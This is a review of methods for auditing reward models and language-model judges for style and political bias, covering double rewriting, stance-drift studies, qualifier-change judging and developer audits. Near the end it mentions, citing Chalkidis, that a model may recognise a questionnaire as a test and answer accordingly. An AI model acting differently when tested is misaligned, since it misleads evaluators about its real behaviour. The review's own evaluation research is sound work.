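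The true effects are unknown for public reward models, but the choice of estimator clearly changed the measured effects. The naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT had trained one of the models to correct several biases in another, including length bias. Under double rewriting, the NCSOFT model's improvement on length was smaller than the naive method had indicated, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

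One published example shows how much polish can affect a score. A reply about shooter games, written without capital letters, scored 0.1167. A longer rewrite scored 0.1546, and shortening that rewrite brought the score to 0.1474. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length, which compares the original with the longer rewrite, is 0.0379. The corrected estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is only 0.0072, so about four-fifths of the apparent effect came from other changes.

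### When the errors do not cancel

Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite remain in the result. In the bluntness example, the rewriter might add a sentence of useful context when it makes a text hedged but not when it makes one blunt. If that sentence raises the score by 0.1, the hedged version would have scored 1.3 without it, and the true effect of bluntness is 0.3 rather than 0.2. Further rounds of rewriting would not remove the error, because the rewriter would add the sentence again each time it made the text hedged.

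Varying the mix of texts, as in the length experiment, can't detect this error when the true effect is unknown. That test shows whether features of the originals still influence the estimate. An error that recurs with every hedged rewrite shifts the estimate by the same amount whatever the mix, so the estimate would look stable but be wrong.

The second rewrite can also exaggerate the attribute it is meant to restore. One of Reber and colleagues' texts is labelled negative but calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite calls it "wonderful", and rewriting that version to be negative again makes it "disappointing". The rewards for the three versions were 0.1005, 0.1023 and 0.0506, so double rewriting gives an effect of 0.0517, about 28 times the single-rewrite figure. This effect measures the difference between praise and criticism, although the original contained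 no criticism. Double rewriting could likewise fill a lightly hedged answer with caveats. After seeing rewrites add words like "annoyingly" and "frustratingly" to neutral questions about folding clothes, Reber and colleagues recommend using only collections in which the attribute is well defined.

Two later papers suggest further safeguards. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether the effect of changing a property is larger than the effect of a harmless rewording. In the bluntness example, that would mean comparing the blunt rewrite with a paraphrase that leaves the hedging alone. *VoirDire* (2026) studies rewrites that reveal which irrelevant properties affect LLM judges, and puts a limit on the damage from imperfect ones:

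error in the recovered directions ≤ 2ρ / λ,

where ρ bounds the unwanted changes and λ is the strength of the intended one. Rewrites therefore need not be perfect, but a small intended change requires very clean ones. This is a problem for hedging, where the intended change may be a few words.

### Political position as the attribute

No published study appears to have applied double rewriting to political position. A language model would rewrite each left-leaning TwinViews statement as a right-leaning one and then back again, and do the reverse for each right-leaning statement. A reward model would then score the rewrites. This would remove differences in polish between the two sides, provided the language model changed the position when asked and kept the rest of the content.

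But both assumptions look doubtful for politics. If the rewriter uses an upbeat tone for left-leaning statements and an indignant one for right-leaning ones, its errors depend on the direction of the rewrite. Each rewrite back to the left restores the upbeat tone, and the estimate counts the reward for that tone as part of the reward for the position.

The minimum-wage table from the first section shows what can happen when the score is not a simple sum. The blunt supporting answer scored 0.90 and the blunt opposing one 0.20. If a rewriter hedges every answer it rewrites, it turns the blunt supporting answer into the hedged opposing one, at 0.40, and then into the hedged supporting one, at 0.60.

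| Comparison | Effect of position |
|---|---|
| True effect among blunt answers | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Original and first rewrite | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| First and second rewrites | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |

The rewriter treats both directions alike, so the first assumption holds. But the correction makes the estimate worse, because double rewriting gives the effect of position among hedged answers, and the question was about blunt ones. An auditor could check for this by measuring how hedged the rewrites are compared with the originals.

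### Counterfactuals written by people

Researchers can also pay people to make the changes. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had crowdworkers change each review's description of the food, service, ambience or noise while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster", but the decor stays excellent and the waiter rude. Five workers checked each edit, and the finished collection has 15,089 texts.

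It is meant to test methods that explain a classifier in terms of concepts such as food quality. The classifier scores the original and edited versions of a review, and the difference is the actual effect of the edit on its output. Each method estimates that effect without the edited version, and its error is the average distance between the estimate and the actual effect. Most methods did not beat a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of opinions and uses that review's score in place of the edited version's. The methods included concept-level Shapley values and iterative nullspace projection, the removal technique that also failed Kumar and colleagues' tests.

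*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human editors with an explicit model of how a text is produced. For a collection about job applications, a program draws values for an applicant's gender, race, education and other properties, some of which depend on each other. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from those values, a template and a persona. To create a counterfactual, the program changes one value, updates every value that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the statement again from the same template and persona.

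On CEBaB, counterfactuals written by language models had explained classifiers better than matching, which looks for a similar existing text. Toker and colleagues found the reverse. They measured how often each method correctly ranks the effects of two changes, and the best matching method scored 0.74, while rewriting by a language model scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. They suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because it consists of human edits, which they are good at imitating.

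The two benchmarks also measure different things. If a program changed a politician's party the way LIBERTy changes an applicant's gender, the politician's positions and vocabulary would change too. Separating stance from style requires reversing one position while keeping the vocabulary, which a human editor could do. Neither benchmark contains political texts or treats style as a concept. For a suitable benchmark, people would write each answer in every combination of position and style, as in the minimum-wage table.

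### Training reward models to ignore style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. Four open reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of cases and the one with a list in 89.5%. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

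For lists, the disagreement was only about 15%, because people liked lists too. A strong preference for a style can therefore match human taste and still distort a political comparison. If one party's texts contain more numbered lists, as Republican tweets did in Tam's data, a reward model that favours lists will give that party higher scores whatever its positions.

The training data probably contributed to the models' preferences. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

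*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a related fix. A language model adds the unwanted feature to an answer that raters rejected, and the reward model learns to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. In both methods, the feature appears in the rejected answer, so the reward model may learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead corrects for style when the reward model is in use. It measures style by counting things like characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, which would miss most differences in hedging or tone.

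Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained for indifference more directly. Their method, Crome, includes pairs of answers that should tie, and adds the penalty

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

To get ties, meaning pairs of answers that should receive equal rewards, Srivastava and colleagues put two existing answers under an unrelated question. Two answers about the minimum wage, for example, are equally useless as replies to a question about baking bread, so their differences in style should not affect the reward. The researchers also tried paraphrases, but warn that a rewrite meant to change only style may alter the content. Using an unrelated question avoids that risk, but it makes differences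 in position irrelevant along with differences in style. The reward model therefore has to learn to separate the two from the rest of its training, in which a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and makes answers better or worse on one of them. Whether political position affects the final reward could depend on that list.

A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares answers in pairs reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, when trained with Crome, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier robust method. On reworded and otherwise altered versions of the test, Crome did better than the other two on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell by about a fifth on these versions, only slightly less than the earlier method's. Some of the changes add irrelevant text or code, so the fall doesn't measure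 sensitivity to style alone.

Of these training methods, only the one in *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) deals with political position directly. The paper turns Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria and uses 89 of them in a reward computed as a weighted sum of scores. Liberal argumentation and conservative argumentation are separate criteria, so the reward can distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither, whereas a single left-right score could give both answers zero.

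The researchers raised the weight on conservative argumentation, lowered the weight on liberal argumentation by the same amount, and left the other weights alone. For each question, they picked the candidate answer with the highest reward, then trained a chatbot on these answers. All three chatbots they tested became more conservative as the weights shifted, including on topics absent from training. Harmfulness and scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed relatively stable.

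Gaebler and colleagues say developers may want to correct a political tilt "without changing accuracy or style", but their main results include no measure of style. If the candidate answers with the most conservative arguments also tend to be blunter, choosing them trains the chatbot to be blunter too. The measure of political leaning would not reveal this, because it relies on GPT-5.6 Luna's judgment of whether liberals or conservatives would like an answer more, and either group may like an answer for its tone.

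## Rewriters and judges that change the position

Huang and colleagues checked their policy rewrites by hand. Larger studies usually leave the rewriting to a language model, and often the checking too.

Either the rewriter or the judge can spoil the experiment. Suppose a detector ignores style and gives 0.90 to every text that supports a policy and 0.20 to every text that opposes it. A researcher has a model rewrite 100 supporting answers in a formal register, and ten of the rewrites oppose the policy. The average score falls from 0.90 to 0.83, and the researcher reports an effect of formality that doesn't exist. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting doesn't help if only the formal version loses the position.

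### Writing an argument and reading it back

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured how often one call to a language model identifies the stance that another call was told to argue. The first call received one of 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". It wrote an argument of at most 100 words without naming the stance. The second call, to the same model, saw only the proposition and the argument, and chose one of the five stances. Liu and colleagues repeated this 100 times for every combination of stance and proposition, with nine models.

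The results for each proposition form a transition matrix T with five rows and five columns. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a text written for stance i comes back as stance j. If every stance survived, the diagonal would contain only ones. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal,

SPR = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5,

which Liu and colleagues then averaged over the propositions. Guessing would give 0.2. The rates ran from 0.438 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.686 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.593, and its losses were very uneven:

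| Stance given to the writer | Same stance | Same side, other strength | Opposite side | To or from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | – | – | 0.297 |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

Plain agreement remained unchanged only 14.7% of the time and usually became strong agreement. Liu and colleagues call this *polarization*, and it accounts for about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's failures to preserve the original position.

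"Agree" and "agree strongly" are on the same side, and may differ only in how blunt the wording is. If only the side matters, GPT-5.4 preserved the position 92% of the time (0.593 + 0.328 for polarization + 0.002 for the reverse change). The figure is 95% for GPT-4.1 but only 68% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The task also makes moderate agreement hard to convey, since a writer who has 100 words and cannot name the stance can signal it only through hedges and concessions.

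Strength of agreement still matters in an experiment on hedging, because a judge that labels plain agreement as strong agreement can't detect whether a rewrite has made a moderate text emphatic.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o-mini, including worked examples and shuffled answer options, but none changed its rate of 0.570 by more than 0.02. In another remedy, which they call reflection, the writer compares its draft with the assigned stance, the reader compares its choice with the argument, and each revises if the two do not match. Reflection raised GPT-5.4's rate to 0.613, and to 0.637 when the prompt asked for the view of an impartial third party. Adding medium reasoning effort raised the rate to 0.775, and plain agreement was preserved 72.2% of the time.

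The gain was entirely in preserving the strength of positions. In the best configuration, GPT-5.4 preserved the side about 91% of the time, slightly less than by default, because it gave a side to more of the neutral texts (39.3%, up from 29.7%). Third-person reflection without the extra reasoning raised the share of "agree" texts rewritten as opposition from 7.6% to 25.2%, and only adding the extra reasoning lowered it, to 1.0%.

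### Nine human readers

A mismatch between the two calls doesn't show which one failed. To find out, Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. The writing call failed if most of them read a different stance from the one assigned, and the reading call failed if GPT-5.4 read a different stance from most of them.

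| Stance given to the writer | Writing at fault | Reading at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agree | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Disagree | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

All 20 texts assigned the stance "agree" argued against abandoning AI, the reverse of what was assigned. One begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The model could argue for abandoning AI, and did so every time the assigned stance was "agree strongly". The "disagree" texts expressed the assigned stance, but GPT-5.4 misread all of them as strong disagreement, along with 19 of the 20 "agree" texts.

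Both the writing and the reading failed, but the writing failed more seriously because it reversed the position, while the reading mostly exaggerated it. The 20 reversals are unusual, however. Across all 112 propositions, only 7.6% of GPT-5.4's "agree" texts were read as disagreeing, and a proposition about abandoning AI may be a special case for an AI model. The exaggeration looks more typical, since most "disagree" texts on other propositions were also read as "disagree strongly".

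People also disagreed with each other sometimes. A single person's label matched the majority label 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4, but each person's own vote counted toward that majority.

When they looked through the arguments, Liu and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes misread a text as opposing a proposition when it supported the proposition but conceded counterarguments or avoided overstatement. They did not count these cases, and the same texts often involved negations or words like "ban", which caused separate problems. If the error is common, a model that checks hedged rewrites will wrongly flag changes of position. A researcher might then discard good rewrites or wrongly conclude that hedging changes a text's stance.

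### One changed qualifier

A judge can also compare the original with the rewrite and decide whether they mean the same thing. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested four models in this role on 80 English passages, changing one expression in each in a way the models should have caught. Forty of the edits changed how possible or necessary something was, 29 changed a frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 changed precision ("roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent").

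The judges saw each edit in three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In the second, the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the edited sentence word for word. The third used the same rewrite and gave the judge a short checklist, with instructions to look at every factual claim, qualification, negation and frequency. The prompt explained that a candidate with the same meaning could serve as a style-only rewrite in an experiment, so each approval in the table is an error.

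| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in a full rewrite | Full rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The totals differ because 36 of the 960 judgements are missing, but none of the differences would be reversed whatever those verdicts were. No judge that gave a verdict on the same edit in both of the first two conditions approved it alone but rejected it in the rewrite. All four judges also rejected every control text that flatly denied the original, so they could recognise a reversed claim even though they often approved a strengthened one.

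Some judges noticed the change and dismissed it. DeepSeek rejected a bare edit that changed "often" to "always" in "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", but it approved the full rewrite of the same passage, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Such remarks were uncommon. The judges' explanations contained both the old and the new word in only 26 of the 166 false approvals of full rewrites, though the explanations had to be shorter than 35 words.

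One annotator chose the 80 edits, so other readers might not agree that all of them change the meaning. A single model, Gemma, wrote all the rewrites and was also the most lenient judge. It approved 34 of the edits in passages it had not rewritten, so bias toward its own prose does not fully explain its leniency.

A more important caveat is that 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed contained another possible shift in meaning, although the prompt had told Gemma to keep every claim and qualification. These possible shifts don't excuse the approvals, since a second change is another reason to reject a rewrite. But they make the benefit of the checklist harder to measure, because a judge may have rejected a rewrite for the other change. Kaliutau also included no full rewrite known to preserve the meaning, so a judge that used the checklist as a reason to reject every rewrite would have had a perfect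 score. GLM even rejected 8 of 77 harmless copies that differed from the original only in a heading.

In a political text, changing "A higher minimum wage often costs jobs" to "always costs jobs" strengthens the claim but leaves the writer on the same side. A judge that approves the change because the side is the same misses the difference in the claim. This mistake matters most in a study of hedging, because the study varies the qualifiers.

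Researchers sometimes replace the judge with an *embedding*, a vector that represents a whole text, and accept a rewrite if its vector is close to the original's. This is a weak check on position. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about research grants that differ only in whether funding "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their embeddings have a similarity of 0.96, which rises to 0.98 when one of the sentences is negated. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) deals with the same weakness in opinions on political and social topics, where two statements can have close vectors because they share a topic or wording rather than a stance.

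### Which way the unintended changes go

A rewriter's mistakes can create a false finding if they go in one direction, whereas mistakes in all directions would mostly blur an experiment's results. Two studies looked for one-directional patterns when language models revise arguments. Both used a collection of student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 of these essays. They report that the revisions tended to favour the cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". When Claude Haiku revised this essay for grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped "perhaps". Its version still concluded that America was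 not ready, although the reason it gave no longer supported that conclusion.

The evidence for a general shift in position consists of such examples and embeddings, which moved in a common direction. Abdulhai and colleagues did not count how many essays changed sides. In many runs, the models also received an expert's comments on the student's claims and evidence, which may have led the models to change the content.

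The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Despite its name, the paper's "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Without expert comments, GPT-5-mini moved the essays' embeddings by about 0.24 under that prompt and by about 0.05 when it revised for grammar. Asking for grammar corrections is therefore safer than asking for a rewrite, but a small edit can still change an argument, as the essay with the swapped drawbacks and benefits shows.

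Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked several open models to improve arguments from the same collection and from others, and reached a different conclusion about tone. Abdulhai and colleagues had found more emotional wording, with positive words up by 37–54% and negative words up by 24–38%. In Huber and Niklaus's detailed analysis of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a little under half of the texts became more negative and just over a quarter became more positive. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.132 to 0.114, so the texts stayed mildly positive but moved towards neutral. German texts, however, became more positive.

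To measure tone, one study counted emotional words and the other scored the balance of positive and negative feeling. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. If an essay starts out mildly positive and its positive words increase by a larger percentage than its negative ones, the balance should also become more positive. The studies also used different models and prompts, and either could matter. A researcher can't apply a correction for tone from one of these studies to another set of rewrites.

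Both studies suggest that rewriting makes text more formal. The models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study cut pronouns by 40–60% and used more nouns and adjectives, while Huber and Niklaus found longer words and merged sentences. A rewrite meant to change only the hedging is therefore likely to change the register too.

Huber and Niklaus also conclude that the meaning of the texts did not change, which seems to contradict the examples about self-driving cars. Their automatic scores cover sentiment, grammar, structure and persuasiveness, but none measures whether a text's position changed. They closely read only ten texts per collection, so their evidence can't rule out the kind of change Abdulhai and colleagues describe.

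Models may also push writers towards taking no side. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among those who relied on it heavily than among those who wrote without it. But the participants chose how much to use the model, and the questionnaire beforehand did not cover their views on money. People with no firm opinion may have left more of the work to the model.

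Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models rewrite the same texts repeatedly and tracked this change. In scientific texts, most of it came with the first rewrite, but in medical texts it built up over successive rewrites. A text rewritten twice may therefore differ in certainty from one rewritten once, even if the prompts asked for the same style.

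### Confident texts without a position

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, created texts that sound sure but take no position, whereas a hedged answer can sound unsure and still take one. They started with 485 explanations that political parties had given for their answers to voting advice questionnaires before the German and Dutch elections of 2025. Gemini 3 Flash put each explanation into a standard form that opened with the party's position, then rewrote it to hide that position.

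The prompt required a confident and even aggressive tone, and it forbade the model to call the party neutral or undecided. It also assigned one of five tactics:

- call the issue a top priority that must fit the party's values, without saying what follows from them
- demand audits or flawless implementation
- set the risks of the policy against its necessity
- present the issue as a balance between two of the party's values
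- attach a condition that nobody could measure

For example, Germany's Christian Democrats supported further military aid to Ukraine. In the vague version, peace in Europe is a priority "of the highest strategic importance" that calls for determined action, but the party never commits to sending weapons.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash then read these passages and answered a question about each party's position. On the German material, their average score, which combines faithfulness, impartiality and suitable caution, fell from 97% with the clear passages to 85% with the vague ones. The models pointed out in only 61% of their answers that the passage did not settle the question, and about a quarter of the answers added claims that were not in the passage.

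A model that judges stance could make the same mistake and assign a side to a text that has none. The experiment doesn't show that the confident tone was the cause, because it didn't include equally vague passages in a hesitant tone. The models also saw the party's name, and where the text was vague they may have relied on information about the party from their training. Replacing the names with labels such as "Party A" improved the results slightly for most parties, but with two of the models it made them clearly worse for BSW, a new German party.

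The rewrites also need checking. Peters and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked a model whether a reader could still determine the party's position, but they do not report how many passages passed. Three other language models scored the answers, without human validation, and their instructions stated that the vague passages had no determinable stance. If a rewrite left the position in, a model that reported it correctly would have lost points.

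Even the standard version altered the style. The prompt told Gemini to preserve the intensity of each explanation, but also let it pad short ones with rhetorical emphasis. Peters and colleagues found that intensifiers such as "extremely" rose from 0.46 to 0.95 per 100 tokens in German and from 0.47 to 1.15 in Dutch. One Dutch party had written that demonstrating is a basic right, and the standard version added that this right needs unconditional protection.

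### Checks for a set of rewrites

An evaluation should first check whether the rewrites take the same side as the originals, and how strongly. It should report side and strength separately, because GPT-5.4's rate was 0.593, but 92% for side alone on the same texts. A transition matrix for each style and starting stance would also show errors that an average hides. If formal rewrites lose the position more often than casual ones, the comparison between them is biased, even if the overall rate is high.

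People who don't know the intended stance should label some of the texts. If the same model writes and labels them, its errors in the two tasks may cancel out unnoticed, and a model used as a judge may also be politically biased. Each of Liu and colleagues' nine readers needed about four hours to label 100 short arguments, so labelling only a sample by hand is more practical. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged whether 282 claims kept their meaning when rewritten. A political sample should include neutral and cautiously worded texts, because Liu and colleagues found that models made errors on them.

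A language model can check the rest if the researcher first tests it on full rewrites with known errors, including reversed positions, changed qualifiers and confident texts that take no position. GLM caught all 74 of the isolated edits it judged but missed 18 of 78 in full rewrites, so a test on isolated edits would have greatly overstated its reliability. The test should also include full rewrites that people have confirmed as faithful, to show whether the judge rejects too much. A judge that catches all of 74 planted errors could still miss up to about 4% of such errors in the long run (3/74, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit).

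A checklist takes little effort and is worth including, as is a display of each original sentence beside its new version. Embedding similarity can help to find off-topic rewrites, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether the position stayed the same. Counts of hedges, intensifiers, pronouns and words per sentence would show whether a rewrite changed more of the style than intended.

Discarding the rewrites that fail these checks changes the sample. GPT-5.4 preserved strong stances almost perfectly but failed to preserve many moderate and neutral ones. Keeping only exact matches would therefore leave mostly emphatic texts, and a detector may respond differently to those than to cautious ones. Correcting the failed rewrites by hand avoids this problem. If there are too many to correct, the researcher can report the failures by stance and style, and show the results with and without them.

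## Auditing what chatbots say and how they say it

Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the stance and the framing of political texts separately in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*. They had eleven open models write about issues such as reproductive rights and climate change. To estimate a model's stance on an issue, they compared its texts with texts that argued for and against. For framing, they looked at which aspects of the issue a model emphasised, which people and organisations it named, and whether it described them positively or negatively.

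The two results can differ, and a single left-right score would hide the difference. Two chatbots might both support abortion rights, but one might write mostly about health and the other about court rulings. Bang and colleagues used "style" to mean only positive and negative wording, so they did not measure hedging or register. Their style measure also overlaps with stance, because praise for one candidate can amount to opposition to another, as in the tweet about Jeb Bush.

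### Counting partisan phrases

Other audits merge position and wording. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared texts by language models with the speeches of American legislators. He collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress used much more than Republicans, and 1,000 with the reverse pattern. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are Democratic phrases on this measure, while "tax increases" and "illegal immigrants" are Republican ones. The models wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and Rozado calculated

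JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of phrase frequencies are, and is 0 when they are identical. A negative result means the model's phrases are closer to those of Democrats. Suppose "estate tax" and "death tax" were the only phrases, and Democrats used them in a ratio of 90 to 10, Republicans 20 to 80, and a chatbot 70 to 30. The chatbot's divergence would be 0.05 from Democrats and 0.19 from Republicans, so its score would be 0.05 − 0.19 = −0.14. With the same phrase frequencies, it would get this score whether it argued for keeping the tax or abolishing it.

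All the chatbots Rozado tested were closer to the Democrats in phrase use. This does not establish their positions, since an answer opposing a higher minimum wage will also contain the phrase "minimum wage". Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where phrase use correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' political bias. This is good evidence that the method works for news outlets, whose vocabulary and positions usually go together, but weaker evidence that it works for chatbots, whose vocabulary may not match their positions.

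Political stance and wording differed in one of Rozado's own models, RightwingGPT, an experimental model with extra training on right-leaning texts. GPT-4o-mini judged its policy recommendations to be mostly right-leaning, but RightwingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday language. If so, even a politically neutral text would score as somewhat Democratic. This probably does not explain the whole result for chatbots, however, because models without chatbot training also favored Democratic phrases, but much less.

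Rozado also had GPT-4o-mini label the viewpoints in the models' recommendations and the sentiment they expressed towards 290 public figures. He gave the models three political questionnaires as well, then standardised the four measures and averaged them into one ranking. A chatbot could therefore reach the same rank through its positions, its vocabulary or its tone. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

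### What the developers' audits count

Developers have split political bias into several criteria. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an audit with about 500 questions. There are five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers on five kinds of bias and gave each an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower means less biased.

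Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on the same topic but from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria.

| Developer | Criterion | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | User invalidation | Tone, such as scare quotes around the user's words |
| OpenAI | User escalation | Tone and position, when an answer amplifies the user's stance |
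| OpenAI | Personal political expression | Position, when the model presents an opinion as its own |
| OpenAI | Asymmetric coverage | Selection of viewpoints |
| OpenAI | Political refusals | Refusal |
| Anthropic | Even-handedness | Depth, engagement and evidence on the two sides |
| Anthropic | Opposing perspectives | Hedging and counterarguments |
| Anthropic | Refusals | Refusal |

The developers did not sort their criteria this way, and the boundaries are unclear. OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral, but it penalises language that amplifies the user's stance. A grader has to decide whether an angry reply to an angry question only mirrors the user's tone or also amplifies their stance.

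None of OpenAI's criteria is specifically about hedging. Its overall score doesn't show whether a biased answer leaned left or right, although comparing the five versions gives some indication. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

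OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how rarely people discuss politics with ChatGPT. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that a tenth of political responses were biased.

Anthropic's even-handedness score compares the help a model gives to each side, so a model can score well by arguing forcefully for both, whatever opinion it would give if asked. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

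Anthropic reports hedging separately, as the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views. For Sonnet 4.5, this was 35%. But the figure would be the same whether the model hedged 35% of its answers to each side or 70% of its answers to one side and none to the other. The even-handedness grade might reflect such a difference, but Anthropic describes that grade in terms of depth, engagement and evidence rather than equal hedging.

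Each developer used one of its own models as the main grader, and that model graded at least one model from its own family. Anthropic checked a sample with other graders. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. Models may be more consistent than people because they apply the instructions more carefully or because they share the same errors, and agreement rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

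Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the graders interpreted even-handedness differently and disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers in which one was clearly more persuasive and better presented, or in which one only remarked that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs down. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how heavily the grader weighs presentation.

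The method has continued in use. A later Anthropic system card (the document released with a model) has a section on political bias and even-handedness, and independent researchers have applied the method in 16 languages.

Another approach is to ask users. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt could get many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Such ratings measure the effect on readers, which is what matters for trust, but they don't show whether readers reacted to a position or to a tone.

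### Tests without room to hedge

Many earlier audits used questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which offers four levels of agreement and no neutral option. These tests are convenient because every model answers the same questions on the same scale, but they prevent a model from giving the balanced or cautious answer it might give a user.

Forcing a chatbot to choose an answer can make a very slight preference look like a firm position. Suppose a chatbot would normally discuss both sides of a proposal, but a test requires it to choose one. It gives "agree" a probability of 0.52 and "disagree" 0.48. If the tester always records the likelier answer, the result will be "agree" every time. The small difference might come from a political leaning, but it might also come from the order of the options or a tendency to agree. In either case, users may never see the chatbot give this answer,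 because it normally discusses both sides.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case against these tests. As Chalkidis (2026) summarises its findings in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, models' answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the questions, reordered the options or made the questions open-ended. Chalkidis adds that a model may recognise a questionnaire as a test and answer accordingly. Rozado also objects that forced choices don't resemble normal use, although he uses three questionnaires in his ranking.

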